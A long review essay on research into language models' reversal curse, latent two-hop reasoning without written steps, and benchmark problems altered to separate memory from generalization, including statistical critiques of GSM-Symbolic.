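Suppose a training sentence has only two tokens, A and then B. Next-token training raises the probability the model gives this sentence, which is p(A) × p(B given A). That probability also equals p(B) × p(A given B), so a model with consistent probabilities would normally get better at the reverse question as it learned the forward one. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, point out that ordinary training does not enforce this consistency. It adjusts the model's prediction of B after A, but never its prediction of A after B, because B never comes first.

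In a very small network, the weights can be pictured as a grid with a number for every ordered pair of tokens, measuring how strongly the first token predicts the second as the continuation. Training on "A B" raises the number for A to B but doesn't change the separate number for B to A. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse never rises above a random guess. In the paper's experiments, the failure persisted in small transformers with different vocabulary sizes, numbers of layers and ways of representing position.

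Documents often state a fact in both orders, so a large model could in principle avoid the reversal curse by learning to expect the second order after seeing the first. Berglund and colleagues therefore describe the curse as a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the model does not learn from its past training how to use new facts. The cause of this failure is less clear, but Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that the network represents the same concept inconsistently and entangles it with others.

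### Changing the question

Some apparent counterexamples keep the one-way training but change how the model has to answer. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on facts about the 2023 celebrities. When given a description from the name-first facts and asked for the name, the models scored less than 4 out of 100 on overlap with the right answer. When the prompt listed four names to choose from, the models picked the right one 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

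The model may be choosing the right name without reversing the fact. It can take each name on the list, recall that person's description in the trained direction and see which one fits. The description-first facts support this explanation. On these, the models scored 85 to 94 when asked for the name directly, but chose correctly from four names only 22% to 31% of the time, because they had not learned to get from a name to a description. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts the models wrote began with a name.

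Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also used four names, but instead of showing them to the model, they compared the probabilities that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave to each. The model was almost always right when the whole training set was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same data. Guessing would get 25%, which is roughly what the model scored before it had seen the facts. They found that fine-tuning had made the model prefer names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. A score near zero therefore reflects this preference as well as missing knowledge.

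Their other experiments make the contrast less absolute. They replaced the words in a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense, so that "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". Fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals such as "abmes include gruds". Related facts may have helped, because if the training text also mentions that eagles have wings, a model may connect eagles with birds without reversing any single statement. The 2023 celebrities had no such connections, so models probably failed more completely on them than they would on facts in ordinary text.

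Written reasoning is another way around the problem. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented celebrities, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to search its memory before answering. In one successful chain of thought, the model looks for a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalls one person after another, ruling out an architect and an astronaut along the way. Each step goes from a name to a description, which is the direction the model learned.

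Without written reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts per question. Written reasoning clearly improved its results, but the model was still seldom right on a single attempt and did far worse than a model with the facts in its prompt. It sometimes recalled a description incorrectly, and it could only check names it had generated. Chaudhry and colleagues had trained it to produce random names from the dataset so that it would be more likely to generate the right one. This kind of search is feasible for 120 invented people, but not for everyone a model has read about.

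### Changing the training

The most direct remedy is to also train the model on reversed text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. Reversing a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth puts his mother's name first, so the model has to predict "Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

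After training on reversed text that kept names and phrases whole, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters went from 0% to 99% on the reverse of name-first facts and from 4% to 70% on the reverse of description-first ones. Reversing the text word by word improved results by only two or three points, perhaps because the model learned the names backwards too. The large gains shrank when Golovneva and colleagues used the method in pretraining and tested it on facts about real celebrities. A model with 1.4 billion parameters could name a parent's famous child in at least one of ten tries for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a model with ordinary training and the same computing budget.

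Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, kept the text in its original order but changed what the model had to predict. They used GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. Two GLM models scored 0% in reverse after next-token training on name-first facts, but 88% and 74% after blank-filling. Because the models and facts were the same, this is strong evidence that the training objective matters. A similar method raised two Llama models from 0% to about 70%. Neither method solved the reverse of description-first facts, where the model has to produce a description.

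The share of tokens hidden during training also matters. In a test by Kitouni and colleagues with pairs of symbols, hiding a fixed share gave only 22% accuracy in reverse, while varying the share at random gave 100%. When the fixed share is small, part of a long name usually stays visible, so the model gets little practice at producing the whole name from the description alone.

Masked diffusion models extend this kind of training to full text generation, starting from hidden tokens and filling them in over several steps, in any order. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, on statements that led from a parent to a child. The models answered 48% and 50% of the reverse questions correctly. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5, a next-token model, got 99% in the trained direction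 and 3% in reverse. Jeon and colleagues present it as a reasoning-oriented model that still has the problem, but they limited answers to 32 tokens, which is too short for the kind of search that Chaudhry's group taught Gemini.

They also found a gap in the usual explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to fill in "___ is B", with B to the right of the blank, but the reverse question is "B is ___", with B on the left, and the model was never trained on that arrangement. They argue that the network stores how strongly B suggests A separately from B's position, so it can use the same association in both arrangements. One-layer models trained in only one order support this, reaching 34% to 56% accuracy in reverse, compared with 0% for a next-token model. Reverse accuracy rose above 99% when the researchers changed how the network represented position, so that position no longer affected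 the stored association and barely weakened access to it.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report overcoming the reversal curse with ordinary next-token training and no reversed facts. They add sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and prove that these are enough in a simplified one-layer transformer. But this failed completely in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. When the training data instead included "The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice" and six copies of the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, the model answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly about half the time.

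This result is an exception to the 2023 pattern, because the model never saw "Bob" followed by "Alice" as his wife. But the added sentence makes the model answer a question about a wife with "Alice". If the model works out internally that Alice's husband is Bob, the sentence also gives it practice getting from Bob to Alice. The method is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% for three-token names, and the model sometimes learned to answer that the wife of Bob is Bob.

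### One stored fact or two

A model that passes the reversal test after any of these remedies may have stored a single fact that it can use in either direction, or it may have stored "A leads to B" and "B leads to A" separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this first by changing what the model had to predict and then by examining its internals.

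They compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that use masking. In masked language modelling, the network fills in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. The second method kept next-token prediction but placed a partly masked copy of each sentence before the full one. For "A is B", the model might read "___ is B" and then have to write "A is B".

One dataset was designed to make the rule of reversal easy to learn. It had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, for a total of 20,000 facts. The models saw 19,800 of these facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. Models trained on next-token prediction still scored near 0% on the missing reversals, so a lack of examples of reversal cannot explain the failure. Models trained with either masking method solved the task almost perfectly and also did better than next-token models on the other datasets.

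The researchers then repeated the masked training without ever hiding A, the entity that the reverse question asks for. They still hid B and the words for the relation. On all three datasets where they could run this test, accuracy fell to zero:

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Next-token training with masked copies | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract entities and relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
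| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the second method, the model still had to write A in the full sentence when the copy did not hide it, but it could simply repeat A from the copy. It needed practice in recovering A from B and the relation. Even this was not always enough, since on the abstract dataset masked language modelling worked reliably only when training hid A at some times and B at others.

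To see how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared each network's internal activity just before it answered the forward and reverse questions. If a model had a single representation of the fact, these two states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts, but they remained far apart. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the step from a fact to its own reverse from the step to some other fact. In the model trained with masked copies, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. In the masked language model, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same entity.

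Both results suggest two separate entries, but they are weaker evidence than the zeros in the table. The two questions have different answers, so we should expect some difference just before the model answers. The distances are also averages over only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that the two directions could be connected in a more complicated way.

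Separate entries for the two directions are compatible with the shared storage that Jeon's group describes. "___ is B" and "B is ___" share the association from B to A. Ordinary training strengthens the association from A to B, which is a different entry even in their one-layer model.

### Whether models can infer that B is A

A model that reverses every statement in its prompt has the relevant logic, at least for statements this simple. After one-way training, it lacks a way to retrieve A when the question contains only B. Ma and colleagues describe the curse as a failure of "very simple logical reasoning", but the control experiment in the 2023 paper had already shown that this is false for statements in the prompt.

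When a model learns an isolated fact in one order by next-token prediction and has to answer at once, it almost never produces the reverse. This was true of GPT-3 in 2023 and still true of Gemma and Qwen-3.5 in 2026. But it is too strong to say that models cannot reverse facts in general, because the same kind of model can reach the right answer with the help of related facts, a list of options or a written search.

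Most of the training remedies work by adding the missing practice at producing A from B. Reversed text does this directly, because A comes after B. So do the sentences that Lampinen and colleagues added to the fine-tuning data, which a model wrote by drawing inferences from the dataset in its prompt. Masked training involves some generalization, since the model learns to recover A with B on one side and can then do it with B on the other. But the model does not derive "B leads to A" from "A leads to B". When Coda-Forno and colleagues left it only "A leads to B" to learn from, it got nothing right.

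A high score in reverse doesn't prove that a model is using logic either, because many statements should not be reversed. "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested whether models keep track of which way each relation runs, using chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. A model trained on unmarked reversed text confused the two directions in 44% of its answers. With markers around the reversed text, it made no such errors.

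## Shortcuts and artificial setups: combining two facts without written steps

A model that can't reverse a fact may still use it in the trained direction as one step in a longer inference. Researchers test this with two-hop questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to get from Johansson to 1984, then from 1984 to the United States. The question never mentions the year, which is called the bridge entity. If the model writes out the year, it then only has to recall which country hosted the Games that year. Whether models can answer without writing out the year matters for safety because people who oversee AI systems rely partly on reading their written reasoning.

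A right answer to the Johansson question is weak evidence of reasoning. She is American, so the training data probably contains many passages that mention her with the United States, and a model could connect the two without using the Olympics. It could also guess, since the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the model may not know when she was born.

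### Questions about real facts

To account for missing knowledge, Press and colleagues (2023) measured what they called the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong even though it knows both underlying facts. If a model knows both facts behind 100 questions and answers 60 correctly, its gap is 40%. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that Press and colleagues found a considerable gap in several models. The measure may still understate how often models fail to combine facts, since some correct answers could come from shortcuts.

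In 2024 a team led by Yang looked for signs that models carry out both steps internally. The evidence was inconclusive because results varied widely between subject areas. Biran and colleagues followed this up and found that a network often worked out the bridge entity, but its later layers didn't use it. A transformer processes each token through its layers in a fixed order. If the layers that link Johansson to 1984 come after the ones that link 1984 to its Olympics, the model works out the year too late to use it in the second step.

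To limit shortcuts in their later test, Yang and colleagues removed questions whose starting point, such as Johansson, might have appeared with the answer in the training data. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or from a partial match. Balesni and colleagues take the results to mean that memorized answers explain most, but not all, of models' success without written steps. They add that filtering documents across a whole pretraining corpus is notoriously hard, so the role of memory remains uncertain.

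Keeping only facts that nobody mentions together may also leave a test with more obscure facts. A model could struggle with these for reasons that have little to do with combining facts.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

Researchers who write all of the training data know exactly what it contains. Wang and colleagues did this in 2024, training small transformers on abstract facts three tokens long. The models first memorized their training examples. They began to answer new two-hop questions only after many more passes through the same data, a delayed kind of learning known as grokking. The skill did not extend to facts that had never appeared in a two-hop question during training.

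Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, built on the same setup to find out exactly when the skill fails. Their eight-layer model learned every fact individually, and some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. Accuracy on new two-hop questions depended mainly on whether the second fact had appeared in those training questions. When both facts had appeared in them, accuracy eventually reached 100%. When only the second had, accuracy rose late in training, but only part of the way. When the second had not, accuracy stayed near chance throughout, whether or not the first had appeared.

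Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to how the work was split between the model's layers. The model had identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer, and the layers above had to combine it with the second relation in the question. But when the model learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers already retrieved the answer and the upper layers only had to pass it on, so the upper layers never learned the fact in a form they could use.

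Two fixes support this diagnosis. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers trained the upper layers further on single facts, supplied as internal states instead of tokens, without any two-hop questions. Accuracy also improved when they made the model run the same four layers twice, so that whatever those layers stored was available again for the second step.

Johnston and Belrose reached a compatible conclusion by measuring capacity. In their experiments, learning to answer two-hop questions took about twice as many parameters as learning only the single facts in the same dataset, as expected if a model has to store each fact twice, once for each position in the chain. Unlike Zhang's group, they found that the model also had to be trained on two-hop questions that used the first fact.

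These networks are tiny and their training data looks nothing like English, so large models may not develop anything similar. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that at least one does. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, arrives at its answers and found some circuits that carry out both steps and others that take a shortcut, which means the same model can both reason and rely on memory.

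### Invented facts in full-size models

Balesni and colleagues wanted a test that a model could pass only by combining facts, and they wanted to use models much closer to those that people use. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two-hop question for this chain asks which city Russ's spouse was born in. They fine-tuned models on the separate facts from all the chains, with 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, to give the models plenty of examples of the skill. They tested the models on the two-hop questions from the other 243 chains, which they had left out of the training data.

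Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o learned the individual facts and combined them well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance.

A score of zero can hide partial progress, as it did in the arithmetic tests of emergent abilities, so the researchers also measured the loss on the correct answers for Llama and Qwen. Throughout training, this loss was nearly the same as the loss on cities taken at random from other questions, so the models had apparently made no progress towards the right city.

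They next tried to remove possible obstacles inside Llama. One was the order of the layers that stored the facts, which Biran's results had already suggested as a possible cause. Order alone could not explain the failure, because if the facts had been stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would have been in a usable order and accuracy should have been around 50%. Even so, the researchers trained only the lower layers on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces, then trained the whole network on two-hop questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance, and the model still could not connect the facts.

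Balesni and colleagues also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through its layers, at the point where the question finishes describing that entity. The model learned to do this for the questions it trained on, but not for new ones. They acknowledge that the signal was also incomplete, because it trained the model to find Hay but not to use her in a second lookup.

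The outcome changed when the two facts appeared together. After fine-tuning on documents that stated both facts of a chain in order, Llama answered some of the held-out questions correctly without written steps. It also answered some correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed in with facts from ten other chains.

The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. If "Russ" and "Showing" always occur in the same short text, the model can learn to associate them directly and ignore Hay. Accuracy fell when the researchers placed facts from three other chains between the two facts, and fell to chance with ten, although the loss remained better than chance. But chance here means a random guess among all cities, and a model that had only learned which cities shared a document with Russ would also beat that. A guess among the cities in that document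 would be a fairer baseline, but the paper did not use it. Accuracy also varied with the random seed. With three other chains, it averaged about 5% over three seeds, but someone who reran the training with another seed got about 25%.

Having the facts in the prompt does not guarantee success either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, on what may be the simplest possible two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years and states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give the birth year of one of the other three. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The best transformers got about 50%, and most of this gain over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Llama 3 8B is about the same size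 as the largest of these models but had far more pretraining data, which may be why it handled a longer list of facts.

The last experiment combined invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on statements that linked fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions, such as who created her favourite language, that also required a fact the model could know only from pretraining. No document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model could not have memorized the answer. The experiment used 17 datasets of this kind and 63 types of question.

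Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, well above chance. Since it could hardly combine a fact it didn't know, the realistic maximum score was closer to 65% than 100%, and it reached about three-tenths of that. Accuracy also varied widely between types of question. Llama was far from dependable at this task, but the result refutes the claim that models cannot combine separately learned facts without written steps.

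### How the curse became a lesson

In the paper's first version, *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni and colleagues tested nine leading models on real facts. Without writing out their steps, the models got no answers right in more than half of the question categories, which the researchers took as further support for the curse. The main text of that version did not include the experiment that mixed invented and real facts. In the current version, they test 19 models on real facts but use the results mainly as background, warning that the right answers may be memorized.

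In the new version, all four models still fail to combine two invented facts from separate documents, but Balesni and colleagues no longer conclude that language models are generally incapable of this. They now say the complete failure may be spurious, caused by a way of learning that differs from how leading models acquire most of their knowledge.

They hypothesize that the network may represent the bridge entity differently as an output than as an input. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. A two-hop question requires the model to use the result of the first lookup directly as the input to the second, which could fail if the two representations differ. Written steps avoid the mismatch because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back as an ordinary input. The hypothesis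 would also explain why moving the facts to suitable layers didn't help, since layer order doesn't affect whether the two representations match.

But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the mixed experiment worked. Fine-tuning trained Llama on "Scala" only as an output, in the facts about Nadia, and the fact about Scala's creator needs it as an input, so the same mismatch should arise. Balesni and colleagues call the result surprising and leave the explanation to future work. They had checked that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not account for the difference.

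The small transformers suggest an answer. Text on the web often refers to things indirectly, so pretraining has probably given Llama practice in using facts about Scala as the second step of a chain. It had no such practice with the birthplaces of the invented spouses in the test. Zhang's experiments showed the same pattern, with a model having partial success when it had practised only the second fact and none when it had practised neither. But this explanation extrapolates from an eight-layer network trained on no English text, and it does not fit well with Johnston and Belrose's finding that the first fact needs practice too. If it is right, an invented fact should be much harder to use as the second step than as the first. This could be tested, but Balesni and colleagues tried only the first position.

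### Better questions about real facts

If models handle invented facts differently from natural ones, researchers can instead ask about natural facts in combinations that probably nobody has written down. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built a dataset of such questions and used it to test models, the latest from late 2025. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Many pages give Tesla's age at death and many list the elements, but few people would have reason to connect the two.

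He tried to rule out other shortcuts. The most common answer to any type of question is right less than 5% of the time, which limits how often guessing can succeed. He avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", because they occur so often beside the name Andrew Johnson that a model hardly needs a separate step to get from one to the other. He also checked that Claude Opus 4.5 knew the underlying facts, so that missing knowledge would not be mistaken for a failure to combine them. It got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

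GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly without written steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% correctly. However, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-hop questions correctly, more than its successor, Opus 4.5. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. These results count against a 2023 forecast by the researcher Leo Gao that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps.

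The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from an unusual prompt, in which Greenblatt added filler tokens after each question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler carries no information about the problem, and the model cannot record intermediate results in it because its content is fixed. But each token gives the network another position at which to compute before it has to answer. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Filler raised Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%. Both of Gemini's two-hop scores measure latent reasoning, but only the 46% measures what the model can do immediately after reading a question.

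Greenblatt could not be certain that Gemini was answering without written reasoning. The model has no setting that turns reasoning off, so he wrote the start of its reply and gave it 20 examples of questions answered directly. He accessed it through an outside service and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This procedure may have lowered the score. But the model may sometimes have reasoned without the service returning that reasoning, which would have raised the score. He put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's results at a little under 10%. He had limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and the scores hardly changed when he lifted the limit. Gemini also failed on four-hop questions, which written reasoning would have made much easier.

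The choice of facts also affected the scores. Greenblatt built the dataset from a small number of question types, such as atomic numbers, US states and winners of Nobel Prizes and Oscars. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. His tentative explanation is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners. A single percentage for "two-hop reasoning" therefore partly measures how readily a model recalls the particular facts in the test.

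Retrieving the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put complete tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated both the tables and the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. He notes that this version requires no knowledge because the model only has to match text from one table to the next.

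The evidence for models from late 2026 is less systematic. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions that Subramani wrote. Subramani instructed both models to give the answer on their first token, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model.

Four of the questions show how accuracy changes as the chain grows. In the shortest, the model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. The second question identifies Belgrade only as the last national capital downstream on the Danube, and Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to 0%. The third also identifies the Danube only as the longest river through Ulm,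 and the scores were 62% and 4%. The fourth also identifies Ulm only as Einstein's birthplace, and the scores were 20% and 0%.

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions, which would be unlikely if the two were equally good. But running a question 20 or 50 times only shows how reliably a model answers that question, and 24 questions by one author are a small sample of the possible questions. Subramani also acknowledges that Astra may have answered some of them without going through every step.

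Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, passing information through the same layers more than once (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited how far it uses the technique. Running layers twice also allowed Zhang's small model to combine facts it had only learned separately. Subramani suspects that recurrent depth helps Astra by giving it several chances to retrieve a fact, but he says OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater general intelligence. Comparing two commercial models cannot show which explanation is right, because the models may differ in many other ways.

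The table lists the main results for answers without written steps.

| How the model got the facts | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts, in separate training documents | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | Chance |
| The same, with control over the layers or a reward for finding the bridge entity | Llama 3 8B | No real improvement |
| Two invented facts, in the same training document | Llama 3 8B | Above chance, but falls to chance with ten other chains in between |
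| Two invented facts, in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
| Birth years and links between people, in the prompt | 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens | About 50% at best; guessing gives 33% |
| Invented first fact, real second fact | Llama 3 8B | About 20% |
| Abstract facts, both practised in two-hop questions | Eight-layer transformer | 100% after long training |
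| Abstract facts, second one learned only singly | Eight-layer transformer | Near chance; much better after running the same layers twice |
| Two real facts, unlikely to appear together | GPT-4 | 9.7% |
| Two real facts, unlikely to appear together | Gemini 3 Pro | 46%, or 60% with filler tokens |
| Three real facts, unlikely to appear together | Gemini 3 Pro | 18%, or 34% with filler tokens |
| Longer chains of real facts, in four related questions | GPT-6 Astra | 20% to 100%, lower for longer chains |

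## Altered test problems: recall or generalization

The best two-hop questions combine facts that probably nobody has written down together. Researchers who study mathematics and puzzles usually start instead with a published problem that may have been in the models' training data. They change its names, numbers, wording or rules, test models on both versions, and treat the drop in score as the part of the original score that came from memory.

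*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why altering test problems might help distinguish recall from reasoning. If an edit changes the right answer, a model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer, while a model that reasons should give the new one. If a paraphrase leaves the answer unchanged, the reasoning model should still get it right, but the memorizing one may fail. The wrong answers therefore matter as much as the score, which can also drop for reasons unrelated to memory.

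### School problems with new names and numbers

The best-known study of this kind uses GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each. They gave these tests to 25 models. The prompts included eight worked examples, and the models reasoned step by step.

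Most models did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% on the originals to an average of 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied from one test to the next, by more than 12 points for Gemma. Mirzadeh's team, most of whom worked at Apple, hypothesized that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

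### Whether the drop is larger than chance

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 original questions right and 91 of 100 altered ones. Both scores depend partly on which questions happened to be on the test. The standard error measures this uncertainty as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions:

- Originals: √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 2.2 points
- Altered questions: √(0.91 × 0.09 / 100) = 2.9 points
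- Gap between them: √(2.2² + 2.9²) = 3.6 points

The 4-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 11 points. Two equally difficult tests would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The gap therefore doesn't show that altering the questions made any difference, let alone that memory was the reason. Researchers would need about 310 questions of each kind for a gap of this size to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

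This calculation treats the two tests as unrelated, although each altered question comes from an original one. A paired comparison uses only the pairs in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. In the clearest case, the model got four original questions right and their altered versions wrong, with no pairs going the other way. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so even this result would miss the threshold. It would take six such pairs, with none going the other way, to pass.

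Testing many versions of each question can provide much more information. Suppose the model averages 91% over the altered versions. If it has a 91% chance on every question, it would score 95% or more on a fresh set of 100 about one time in ten. If it always solves 90 of the questions and has a 10% chance on each of the other ten, its average is still 91%, but it would reach 95% on a fresh set only about one time in 600. The gap between 91% and an original score of 95% is therefore weak evidence of a difference in the first case and strong evidence in the second. Only the results for individual questions can show which case applies.

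Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, did not have those individual results, so they compared the total scores Mirzadeh's group had published. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference between scores on the original and altered questions was not statistically significant. Three models did significantly worse on the altered questions and one did significantly better.

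Two of these four significant differences depend on figures that look like copying errors. The published table gives the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B exactly the same average and spread on the altered questions, although their original scores were 61% and 74%. It also gives the two versions of Gemma 7B the same average and spread as each other.

When Ivanova and colleagues combined results from seven models of different families or sizes, they found weak evidence of a general decline. They also showed that the variation between tests is unsurprising. If Gemma had a 79% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0.

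In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should solve every version that differs only in names, and someone who doesn't should solve none. They show that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had solved. These failures are evidence of unreliability, but not of memorization in particular, because a model that follows the right steps and sometimes makes mistakes would also be inconsistent.

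Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and used a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between questions. The change in score was significant for eight models, but their first method of calculation had given ten, so the count depends on the statistics as well as the models. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small drop, because 100 original questions are too few to detect one reliably. All 20 models were older ones with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

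### Larger numbers

The altered questions also contained larger numbers. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, but the template replaces 62 with a number between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in sums of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get all the arithmetic in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template.

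Długosz and colleagues found the same shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset. When they allowed for this shift, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight remaining models. With Microsoft's Phi-2, the drop also disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the only explanation they could find was reliance on learned patterns.

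Mirzadeh's group had checked the arithmetic and considered it too accurate to matter. In Gemma's written solutions, 98.9% of calculations were right on the original questions and 98.3% on the altered ones. But if a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. That 2.3-point gap would explain less than a third of Gemma's 7.9-point drop.

### Irrelevant details

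*GSM-Symbolic* also tested models on problems with an irrelevant detail added. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding such details lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was significant for every model, so the dispute over this test is about what caused the drop.

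People usually mention things because they matter, so a model could reasonably guess that the small kiwis shouldn't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added detail might reasonably affect the answer, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets had later counted as two-pointers. On the remaining 117 of 945 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

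This is good evidence that ambiguity can cause a large drop, but it may overstate how well models ignore irrelevant details. A language model chose which details were truly irrelevant, so it may have kept the ones that language models find easy to ignore. A second check by Opus kept about three times as many questions, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Without access to Apple's questions, nobody can tell how many were ambiguous.

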